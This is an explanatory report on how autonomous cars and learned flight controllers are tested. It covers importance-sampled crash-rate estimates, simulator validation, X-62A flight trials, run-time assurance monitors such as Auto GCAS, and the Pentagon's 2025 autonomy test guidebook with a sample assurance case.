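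Long trips cause a different problem, because a trip's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision in it. In the Michigan simulations, each vehicle chooses among 33 manoeuvres (31 levels of acceleration or braking and a lane change to either side) ten times a second, so eight vehicles make 1,040 decisions in 13 seconds. If altering each decision raised the average squared weight by 1%, all 1,040 together would multiply it by about 31,000, and the number of trips needed would grow roughly in proportion. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) states more generally that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of variables unless the tester chooses the altered distribution well.

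### Training the other drivers

Feng and colleagues limit the problem by altering very few decisions. Every simulated vehicle follows a model of ordinary driving that gives a probability for each manoeuvre. The model was built from two large collections of recorded driving. At each step, a formula estimates whether a crash is possible within about a second. If not, the traffic continues as normal and the ratio for that step is 1. If a crash is possible, the formula identifies the most dangerous vehicle and its most dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre, from 0.001 to 0.999.

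The network learns this probability by reinforcement learning. A trip without a crash scores zero, and a crash incurs a penalty proportional to the product of two weights, one for the traffic the network would create and one for the traffic that produced the training data. The average penalty is the part of the estimate's variance that the network can change. The network minimizes it by producing the same mix of crashes as ordinary traffic, but far more often. Adaptive stress testing, used on ACAS X, also trains the surroundings to cause failures, but it searches for likely failures and does not estimate a rate.

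Standard reinforcement learning did not work here because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, and the random variation from those moments obscured the little information that crashes supplied. The team's "dense" version discards the uneventful moments and joins the dangerous ones together. In a preliminary trial whose only aim was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The dense version learned to cause more crashes, while the standard one made no progress.

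In one variant, the network learned from traffic it generated itself. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like success, but the finished system underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues explain that such a network never learns about crashes missing from its own traffic, and can learn to leave out crashes that are hard to evaluate. The scoring encourages this because every crash loses points and a trip without one loses none. They fixed the problem by collecting training data from traffic in which the dangerous manoeuvre always had a 1% chance, whatever the network had learned. They could detect the error because they had a result from plain simulation to compare with, but a tester who needs the faster method usually won't have one.

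### The reported speed-up and the check

The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
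| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused a crash on about one trip in 310, compared with one in 6.3 million in ordinary traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of test trips needed fell only by a factor of 2,100 because the weights were unequal. With equal weights, about 9,300 trips would have been enough.

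To check the result, the team ran about 234 million trips in ordinary simulated traffic and 3.15 million in the trained traffic. After weighting, the crash rates matched, as did the breakdown by type of crash, the speeds at impact and the distances in near misses. The same trained traffic also gave an accurate crash rate for a second driving program, without retraining.

This is good evidence that the method works, but it is less precise than the number of trips suggests. At the measured rate, 234 million ordinary trips contain only about 37 crashes, so the benchmark is uncertain by about a third in either direction. The comparison would probably not have revealed a bias of 20%, and the figures for each type of crash are based on even fewer crashes.

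### A real car among virtual ones

For the last two rows, the team drove a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving program, around two empty test tracks in Michigan. A simulator tracked the Lincoln's position, moved virtual vehicles around it and sent their positions to the car by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The Lincoln physically braked and steered to avoid these vehicles, and colliding with one did no damage. For 156 laps to give the stated precision, at least 25 or so must have ended in a virtual crash.

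The team also drew the virtual cars into the Lincoln's camera images, but the driving software got their positions from the radio messages. The crash rate therefore reflects the car's decisions and control, but not whether its cameras and lidar would have detected the other cars. The test could not have revealed a classification fault like the one in Uber's software.

The largest speed-ups are also a poor guide to how much testing the method would save in real traffic. With the full traffic model, even the accelerated test would have taken about 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so the team used a simpler model of how people drive. The track results show that the equipment works, but they don't reliably indicate the Lincoln's crash rate in real traffic, and nobody could drive the 25 million laps needed to check them.

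Some of the same researchers have since proposed a broader assessment, to be run by an independent tester, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The assessment combines a test of basic competence in controlled scenarios with a test in realistic traffic that estimates how often dangerous events occur.

### What the estimate takes for granted

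Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it matches simulation of ordinary traffic. They argue that this simulation represents real roads because they built it from recorded driving, but that claim needs its own evidence. In the earlier example, suppose real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes and also brake hard twice as often. The true crash probability is then four in a million, but the estimate stays at one in a million with a statistical error of 10%. Running more trips would reduce that error but would not move the estimate closer to four in a million.

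Dangerous manoeuvres are rare in ordinary driving, so the recordings probably contain the least data on the events that matter most to the estimate. If someone later measures how often drivers actually cut in, importance sampling lets testers reweight the crashes they have already simulated without running new trips.

A wrong probability is easier to correct than a missing situation. The 2023 study modelled the movements of other vehicles and the layout of the road, and left weather and other conditions to later work. Its test oracle checks only for collisions, so a car that drove past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would pass. Leahy and colleagues point out that nobody can model aspects of the surroundings they don't know about, and the National Academies committee adds that in an open world new kinds of object appear even inside the operating domain. If a simulator has no state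 for a pedestrian trapped under a car, as in the Cruise crash, it gives that event a probability of zero, which weighting can't correct. Tests generated from a Petri net have a similar gap if the net leaves out an actor.

### Repeating simulated tests in the real world

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same test in the simulator and with a real car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* did this with a car and a pedestrian on a track. It took two scenarios that had gone badly in simulation and ran them eight times in total. Five runs were unsafe, and in one of these the car braked, crept forward while the pedestrian hesitated, and hit it. Simulation had clearly helped to find real faults, but with so few runs, the proportion of predicted failures that are real could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

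The distances matched less well. In one test that was safe in simulation, the car's closest distance to the pedestrian was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track. In another scenario, the closest distance on the track varied from 3 to 14 metres, so there was no single real result for the simulator to reproduce.

A simulator that is easier than the real world gives testers false confidence, because the car passes tests it would fail on the road. If the simulator is harder than the real world, or wrong in other ways, it raises false alarms and engineers waste time on faults that don't exist. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real tests. About three-quarters of the studies tried to reduce that difference. Most compared one kind of measurement, such as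 how similar the camera images were or how closely the car's path matched. Only three covered sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together.

Making simulated images look better can leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail when the car is braking at the last moment. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to publish how often simulated and real tests of the same scenario give different pass-or-fail results, counting false confidence and false alarms separately.

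Paired tests can also correct a simulator's errors. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a standard statistical technique called control variates. Let R be the average result of a few real drives, S₁ the average when a simulator recreates those same drives, and S₂ the average over many more simulated drives. The estimate is

R + c(S₂ − S₁),

where c depends on how closely the simulated and real results rise and fall together. If the simulator makes every gap between cars half a metre too wide, S₁ and S₂ are both half a metre too high and the error cancels. If its results are unrelated to reality, the best value of c is zero and the simulator contributes nothing. In a test at intersections, 138 real drives with simulated twins measured the average closest distance to another vehicle as precisely as 807 real drives alone.

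This is the most convincing use of an imperfect simulator, because real drives limit the effect of its errors. It works for distances because every drive provides them. If a crash happens once in a million trips, the 138 real drives would almost certainly include none, leaving no crash data to correct the simulator.

### Simulators generated by neural networks

Engineers used to build simulated streets by hand or reconstruct them from a recorded drive. Since 2025 several companies have been replacing these methods with neural networks trained on video. The network generates the next camera image from the recent images and the car's latest action. The car's software responds to that image with another action, and the cycle repeats. Developers call the network a world model, and here it serves as the test world model.

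Waymo (2026) adapted its simulator from Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The simulator produces both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or replay a recorded drive with the car making a different choice. Because Genie 3 was trained on a huge variety of videos, the simulator can also generate things Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as the tornado and the elephant shown in the announcement.

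Reconstructed scenes stop looking realistic when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route. Waymo says its generated scenes stay realistic, but no sensor recorded the new route, so nobody can compare the generated images with what the car would have seen there. Waymo's announcement gives no figures comparing simulated drives with real ones. An elephant added on request can expose a fault in the software, but its frequency is unknown, so testers cannot weight the scene and include it in a crash rate.

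Other developers have published comparisons. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares the same driving software's decisions on real images and on the simulator's versions of them. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of frames. This comparison measures the effect on the car's decisions, which is what matters, but small disagreements can add up. The software makes a new plan about every half second. If 1% of its go-or-stop decisions changed independently, about one ten-second run in six would contain a changed decision. The other road users also followed their recorded paths, so the simulation did not test how they would react to the car.

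*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) tests whether a simulator can be used to distinguish good driving software from bad. Six versions of Xiaomi's software ranked in the same order in the simulator as in real vehicles, both for dangerous lane changes and for late braking. The correlations had magnitudes of 0.88 and 0.84, but with only six versions, the true value behind the 0.84 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. A correct ranking would help a developer choose which version to release, but even the best of the six could be too dangerous.

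*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares two simulators that use the same driving software, traffic and starting positions but different images, one generated and one reconstructed. Any difference in the driving therefore comes from the images. Matching results would not prove that either simulator is accurate, because both could be wrong in the same way. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes using generated scenes to reproduce known failures and then to train the software. Road testers reported better driving afterwards, but the paper does not measure the improvement.

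*Beyond Simulation* (2025) found that a traffic simulator that scores high on realism may still work poorly for training driving software.

### Moving the problem from the car to the model

Simulation with trained traffic can greatly reduce the driving a test requires. The two-lane highway test would have taken 76 million kilometres of ordinary driving, but it needed the equivalent of only about 36,000 kilometres in the trained traffic. Testers can also stage collisions safely and repeat all the tests after every software update, whereas results from road driving apply only to the software version tested.

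The objection is that testers now have to trust the simulator instead of the car. Checking the simulator's crash rate directly would require the real driving that simulation is meant to avoid, since confirming a simulated rate of one crash per million trips to within 10% would take 100 million real trips. Testers instead check more common events, such as braking and near misses, and assume that a simulator that gets those right also gets crashes right. Bishop's shortcut of inferring deaths from crashes relied on a similar assumption.

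The exchange is still worth making for some parts of the problem. Ordinary driving can be recorded on a large scale without driverless cars, and many manufacturers can use one good traffic model to test many versions of their software. Simulated sensors are harder to reuse. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that real and synthetic images that look alike can produce different responses inside a neural network. Evidence that one network responds to both in the same way may not hold for the next network, so an update to the car's perception software can require validating the simulator again.

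How much validation a simulation needs depends on its use. An engineer looking for faults can tolerate false alarms, because a track test will expose them. Someone estimating a crash rate needs events to occur at the right frequencies, realistic sensor errors and a reason to believe that nothing important is missing. Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which writes vehicle regulations used in many countries, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusions about conditions outside those compared. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, also checks simulations against physical tests, but its procedure allows simulated cars to have perfect perception.

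Neither approach gives a general rule for converting simulated trips into real ones. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) gave a worked example of a formal argument from agreement between simulated and real results to a claim about safety. They call it a first step. They also found that neither scenario-based nor mileage-based testing is better in every case.

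## Flight tests of learned controllers on the X-62A

In December 2022 the US Air Force Test Pilot School and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let neural networks trained in simulation fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. By September 2023 the networks were manoeuvring it at close range against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Nobody could prove in advance that the networks were safe, so the testers proceeded in small steps, kept pilots in the cockpit, and relied on an older safety system that could disconnect the network.

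### From simulated dogfights to real ones

The flights were part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), DARPA first held a simulated contest to reduce the risk of the later live flights. Eight finalists entered programs, called agents, ranging from hand-written rules to pure machine learning. The agents fought one another, opponents supplied by DARPA, and expert fighter pilots.

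The agents that later flew the X-62A learned by trial and error. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the programme's managers say the agents consistently beat human pilots after "billions" of simulated runs. Those simulations left out the aircraft's structural limits, so an agent could have won with a turn that would damage a real F-16. The team added the limits before live flights began.

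*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that engineers next tested each agent's software in simulation, then connected it to real hardware in simulated flight, and only then flew it. Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* reports that the laboratory also developed smaller live aircraft for the programme.

The opponents were still simulated on the first X-62A flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between ACE and a second programme. Engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, gives an example in which the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. Pilots suggested a rule of thumb that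 tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company says the next flights were more precise and safer.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The testers started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Starting with defence makes sense because a defender tries to get away from the other aircraft, while an attacker has to approach it.

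### The record of 21 flights

The main figures come from the Air Force's own account, Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, and from a DARPA video quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*:

| Measure | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Test flights, December 2022 to September 2023 | 21 |
| Changes to flight-critical software | Over 100,000 lines |
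| Violations of the training rules | 0 |
| Times a safety pilot switched off the agent in a dogfight | 0 |
| Closest distance to the crewed F-16 | 2,000 feet |

If one unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights, the record would show with 95% confidence that its chance of breaking a rule was below about 13% per flight. But engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, so the bound for any single version is weaker. The total is also slightly unclear, because Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, while the official count runs through September 2023, when the dogfights took place.

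The zero for safety pilots counts only uses of the switch they controlled. Kohler gives no figure for how often the aircraft's automatic limits disconnected an agent, which would be a better measure of how the agents behaved. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials also withheld the results of the dogfights, citing national security. Those results would have shown how much of the agents' success in simulation carried over to real flight, though even a winning record would not have shown that the agents were safe.

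The X-62A's automatic limits, called safety trips, date from the late 1990s. The Air Current explains that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that every test was "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16. The team could change its agents every day because it left the safety trips unchanged.

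Two aircraft can each stay within their own flight limits and still collide. The Air Force says the aircraft in these tests came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that is their combined closing speed, they would cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, which leaves a safety pilot almost no time to notice and correct a bad turn. The agents therefore had to follow the separation rules themselves. According to the programme update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the team tested whether they did so "in advance of formal verification methods", which did not yet exist for such software.

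### Run-time assurance step by step

Safety trips are a simple form of run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor supervises a controller that nobody has been able to verify. A more advanced monitor predicts whether the aircraft could still recover:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the aircraft to predict its state a moment later if it carries out the command.
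3. From that predicted state, the monitor simulates a fixed recovery manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and pulling up.
4. If the recovery would stay within every limit, the command goes through.
5. If it would not, a simple verified controller carries out the recovery immediately, while there is still room.

The aircraft must start in a state from which it can recover, and the monitor then accepts only commands that keep it in such a state. The safety argument does not depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its commands, so that controller can be a neural network that changes every day. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) emphasises the separation between the untrusted controller and the components that keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can verify the monitor and the recovery controller by established methods, such as the DO-178C process, and optimise the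 untrusted controller for performance.

### A minimum-altitude example

Suppose an aircraft must stay above 10,000 feet and is sinking at 400 feet per second. The recovery takes one second to start and then accelerates the aircraft upwards at 128 feet per second squared, about four times gravity. With sink rate v, delay t and upward acceleration a, the height lost is

vt + v²/(2a) = 400 × 1 + 400²/(2 × 128) = 400 + 625 = 1,025 feet.

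The monitor checks ten times a second, and the aircraft falls 40 feet between checks:

| Altitude now | Altitude at next check | Lowest point if recovery starts at next check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,100 feet | 11,060 feet | 10,035 feet | Allow the command |
| 11,060 feet | 11,020 feet | 9,995 feet | Take over now |

At 11,060 feet the aircraft can still recover without breaking the limit, but only if the monitor takes over immediately rather than at the next check. The aircraft then comes out of the dive at 10,035 feet. The height needed to recover rises quickly with speed, reaching 3,300 feet at a sink rate of 800 feet per second.

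This guarantee depends on the numbers in the model. If the recovery takes 1.5 seconds to start, the aircraft sinks to 9,835 feet. If the altimeter reads 200 feet too high, the result is the same. If the pull-up reaches only three times gravity, the lowest point is about 9,827 feet. All three errors together would take the aircraft about 570 feet below the limit.

Engineers could add a safety margin of 600 feet to cover all three errors, but the monitor would then take control 1.5 seconds earlier, even in dives from which the main controller was about to recover. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this trade-off between a monitor so cautious that it switches to the recovery controller too readily and one that misses dangerous situations and lets the aircraft leave its safe limits.

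### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best evidence that this principle works in service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash that the pilot is not avoiding, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The untrusted controller here is the pilot, who may be unconscious from high acceleration, disoriented, or concentrating on a target.

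Air Combat Command reports that the developers' tests included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and representative of real emergencies, they would show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 560 uses. The Air Force began installing it on F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots in its first four months. Fighter Sweep describes a later case in which the system began to recover a student pilot's aircraft at 8,760 feet and 652 knots.

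The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which account for three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The saves show that automatic recovery works in real emergencies, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of emergencies in which the system should have acted and did not.

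The record is also weaker evidence for learned controllers, because the risk of a crash depends on how often the monitor has to act. Suppose a monitor fails once in 560 uses. A human pilot who needs it once in 100,000 flights would crash once in 56 million flights, while an agent that has learned to fly close to the ground and needs it once in ten flights would crash once in 5,600. A good monitor reduces the evidence required about the agent, but testers must still measure how often the agent needs it.

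### A gentler monitor on the X-62A

A sudden switch to a recovery manoeuvre also interrupts whatever the aircraft was doing. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe an alternative called Guardrails, which they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. It blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × recovery command, with λ = e^(−βm).

Here m is the aircraft's smallest margin during a predicted recovery, and β determines how sharply the system reacts as the margin shrinks. Suppose β is one per 100 feet, the pilot commands 0.5 g to push the nose down, and the recovery requires 3 g. With 300 feet of margin, λ is 0.05 and the aircraft receives a command of about 0.6 g. With 100 feet, λ is 0.37 and the command is about 1.4 g. With no margin left, the recovery controller has full control.

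A human pilot replaced the untrusted controller and tried to break the limits. Over 14 test points in five flights, the system kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and outside a forbidden area. Singletary and colleagues report complete success, but the measured acceleration exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Their model treated the aircraft as a single point, ignored wind and simplified how the controls respond. The real controls responded in a more complicated way, which caused the overshoots.

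The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them, and the system began to intervene relatively far above the floor. Giving the recovery controller more authority would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep partial control.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related system, with a neural network as the main controller, in a simulation of the X-62A. After tuning, the monitor kept the aircraft from colliding or entering forbidden areas. Because the test was simulated, it does not show how a learned agent would react to repeated corrections in real flight.

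### Decisions that a monitor cannot check

A monitor can enforce a limit if it can measure the relevant quantity and predict how it will change. Altitude, acceleration and distance from a known boundary meet this condition. Separation from another aircraft is harder to guarantee because the prediction also depends on an assumption about what the other pilot might do. Limits can also conflict, for instance when pulling up to avoid the ground would take the aircraft towards another one overhead.

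Target identification does not meet the condition at all. The ACE agents had to follow rules such as keeping a clear line of fire, and a monitor can check the geometry of a shot. But this check cannot catch a misclassified target, and neither can the proof that a weapon never fires at anything classified as friendly. A second sensor might catch the mistake, but its classifications would need the same testing.

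Search points out that the agents in ACE received the other aircraft's state directly, as a list of fewer than 100 numbers, so the tests did not show whether they could work it out from sensor data. The tests also had no electronic jamming and no uncooperative opponent. The clean safety record is therefore evidence about manoeuvring with good information. The Aviationist (2026) reported in February that the X-62A was due to receive a radar, which would let testers see whether agents can identify targets and tell them apart.

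Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military aviation had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems. The first edition of the civil standard now in draft would not cover these agents because it excludes learning by trial and error. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from AIAA, the US aerospace engineers' society, names safety assurance as one of the field's two most critical gaps.

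### Missile evasion and uncrewed fighters

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers at Lockheed Martin used the X-62A for a project called Have Remy, which trained agents to dodge missiles. Aerospace America reports that they started with dozens of agents in simplified simulations, where they varied the conditions at random so the agents would learn to adapt. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five flew in about six live flights against simulated missiles. The crew took control when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit, or exceeded a safety limit.

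The agents mostly flew recognisable evasive manoeuvres, but in one case an agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose down, lifting the crew out of their seats. A monitor would not stop this if the forces stayed within limits, yet a pilot flying alongside might not expect it. The participants wanted to know whether skills learned in simulation would transfer to flight and concluded that they did. They did not judge the project by the share of missiles evaded, because some were impossible to avoid.

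The Air Force now wants similar software for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters that will fly with crewed ones. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* reports that agents flew the XQ-58A, an earlier uncrewed jet, after millions of hours of simulation, flights on the X-62A, and tests with the XQ-58A's own hardware. An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot aboard to take control after a trip, so the recovery controller must keep it flying safely, or a remote operator must take over through a radio link that could fail.

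Tests of the new aircraft have advanced in stages, much like the release of driverless taxis. Anduril's YFQ-44A made its first test flight in October 2025, flying semi-autonomously (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). By September 2026 General Atomics' FQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters but had not yet begun trials of working as a team with them (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). In October an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44 from the cockpit with high-level instructions, a role that *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) likens to a quarterback's.

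In November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several Collaborative Combat Aircraft in formation and carried out tactics for fighting opponents beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). By December, four of the first aircraft were in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

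These announcements show that the software can perform increasingly difficult tasks. To estimate how often it fails, an outside assessor would need the number of attempts, the software version used in each, and a record of every intervention by a monitor or operator.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the US defence think tank CNAS, recommends that test-safety policies account for the different risk to life when nobody is aboard. Over an empty range, testers could then explore failures they would never risk with a crew. That freedom cannot extend unchanged to formation flights, where an error by the uncrewed aircraft could kill the pilot of the fighter beside it.

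## The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook and the proposal to license systems task by task

In September 2025, the office that paid for the 2015 workshop published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the fullest official statement of how the US military tests machines that act without an operator. It covers military systems that act physically in the world, whether programmers wrote their rules or the systems learned them in training, but not software that only advises people. Its guidance to test teams is not binding. The workshop, whose organisers asked people to look ahead ten years, listed eight challenges. The guidebook lists 15, with separate entries for data, ethics, black-box components and learning after release.

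### Twenty-nine methods and fifteen challenges

The guidebook contains a matrix showing which of 29 methods help with each of the 15 challenges. The methods range from statistical test design and simulation to keeping safety-critical code separate from the rest, so that a change to one part doesn't require retesting everything.

A cross doesn't show how much a method helps, or whether all the methods in a column are enough when combined. The "end-to-end" process, a plan for using the other methods together, has a cross against all 15 challenges, but its detailed description lists only six.

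The Department of Defense acknowledges that no single method can produce enough evidence for a comprehensive argument that a system is safe and effective. It also does not claim that its methods together are "sufficient to guarantee success", so a programme could apply all 29 and still not know whether it had done enough. The Department left the guidebook's chapter on test resources for a later addendum and was still developing its tools for comparing machines with human performance standards.

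### Black boxes and untested conditions

Testers call a component a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its reasoning. The Department gives the example of a vision system that stops a vehicle whenever it sees a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. Such a system would pass any test in which the only red objects were stop signs.

Adequate testing is difficult because a system could meet so many different conditions. The Department lists weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and teammates, and estimates that their combinations could easily run to billions or trillions.

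In its discussion of these two challenges, the Department recommends the following methods:

| Challenge | Recommended methods |
|---|---|
| Both | Continuous testing, assurance cases, mixed live and simulated testing, testing after acceptance, run-time assurance, automated search for outliers and boundaries |
| Black boxes only | Open system architecture, separate tests of AI models, adversarial testing, cognitive instrumentation |
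| Test adequacy only | Statistical test design, simulation, experimentation, formal verification, hazard analysis, automatic variation of conditions, failure-path testing, mission-based testing, performance growth curves |

The guidebook does not include formal verification among its methods for black boxes. The Department considers it expensive for large systems and possibly unsuitable where software interacts with the physical world in complex ways. Those concerns apply to a network that interprets camera images, but the Reluplex proofs show that formal verification can work on a small network with a few clearly defined inputs, even though its weights are no easier to interpret than the camera network's. The only further reading the Department recommends on formal verification is about a DARPA programme on software that resists hackers.

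IDA took almost the opposite view in the technical volume of its 2016 study. It called formal methods the only way to analyse future autonomous decision-making robustly, but acknowledged that some state spaces are too big to analyse in a reasonable time. Later results support the narrower claim that proof works for small decision networks, while most of perception still needs testing.

Performance growth curves extrapolate from a falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli rejected this approach for the most critical software. The Department says most of these models don't account for changes in the environment.

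The methods for test adequacy leave out cognitive instrumentation, which records a machine's internal states. This is questionable because nobody can test trillions of conditions, so testers have to extrapolate, and they have better grounds for doing so if they know why the machine acted as it did. In an IDA briefing, *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, Tate (2019) makes this argument for wanting the right behaviour for the right reasons.

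A second short paper, Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a vehicle that hits a tree. The vehicle might have failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it as a tree, or failed to understand that vehicles cannot drive through trees. It might also have planned the wrong path, or chosen to hit the tree to avoid something worse. A vehicle that avoids the tree could still have any of the first four faults and have been lucky, which only a record of its reasoning would reveal.

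Some learned components have no such record. Tate's briefing describes PilotNet, an Nvidia neural network that steers a car directly from camera images. When researchers worked out which pixels influenced the steering, they found that the network almost ignored the road surface and responded to features that indicate where the road ends. PilotNet keeps no internal model of the terrain that testers could compare with a map of the test range.

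### Cheap tests, accurate tests and the model that connects them

The Department's recommended test cycle starts with a single component, such as a target detector and its camera:

1. Testers run the component through a very large number of fast, simplified simulations.
2. They use the results to find the conditions in which it works, fails or gives mixed results.
3. They drop the conditions in which it is sure to fail or succeeds easily, and use the remaining ones for a few accurate tests with real hardware, human operators or live flights.
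4. If the accurate tests disagree with the simulations, testers look for a flaw in the simulation's model or assumptions, repair it and run the cheap tests again.
5. If the two agree, testers add more components or harder conditions and repeat the cycle, until they are testing the whole system.

The Department suggests that fast simulation can examine trillions of scenarios. If each scenario took one second on one processor, a trillion would take 10,000 processors about three years, so the simulations at this stage have to be very simple.

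Suppose testers simulate 100,000 drone flights near power lines. The drone always clears the lines by day, nearly always hits them in fog, and has mixed results at dusk, so the testers make all 40 live flights at dusk. If the drone does worse than predicted, they may discover that the simulator makes cables too easy to see. Correcting the simulator improves the predictions for all 100,000 flights, which the 40 live flights could not do alone.

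However, the simulator is also used to choose the conditions for the live tests. Suppose it leaves out glare, which makes the real drone hit cables on 20% of daytime flights. None of the 40 live flights takes place by day, so their results don't reveal the omission. Moving ten of them to randomly chosen daytime conditions would give an 89% chance of at least one collision. If glare caused a collision on only 1% of daytime flights, the chance would be about 10%.

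The Department holds that testers learn little from conditions in which they already know the result. That is true only if the simulator is accurate in those conditions, so some live tests should cover the supposedly easy conditions to check the simulator.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a disagreement. If a simulator predicts success on 95% of flights and the drone succeeds on 17 of 20, or 85%, the simulator may still be right, because a result at least that poor would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The Department therefore asks testers to apply published statistical criteria and to compare the spread of the results as well as the average.

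### An assurance case for one task

The cycle produces several kinds of evidence, which the Department wants testers to combine in an assurance case. Tate's briefing stresses that "a pile of evidence is not an argument". Testers start with a claim about the system, divide it into smaller claims, and explain how the evidence supports each one. They should also list possible defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

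Suppose a drone's task is to photograph open, flat ground by day in light wind, and the main claim is that it will hit an obstacle on no more than one flight in 10,000. The figures are invented:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The drone flies only in the stated conditions | Tests of a lock that prevents take-off in strong wind | The wind rises during the flight |
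| It meets no more than one obstacle per flight | Maps and flight records | Somebody has put up new masts |
| It detects at least 99% of obstacles | 299 staged encounters without a miss | Real obstacles are harder to see |
| It plans a safe route around any obstacle it has detected | Mathematical proof | The drone misjudges its own position |
| If detection fails, a separate monitor prevents at least 99% of collisions | 299 simulated encounters with the detector switched off and no collision | The monitor misses the same obstacles |

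If all five claims are true, the chance of a collision on one flight is at most

1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

which meets the limit. Each set of 299 clean trials gives 95% confidence in its own claim. The chance that at least one of those two claims is false could therefore be as high as 10%, even if every trial was independent and realistic.

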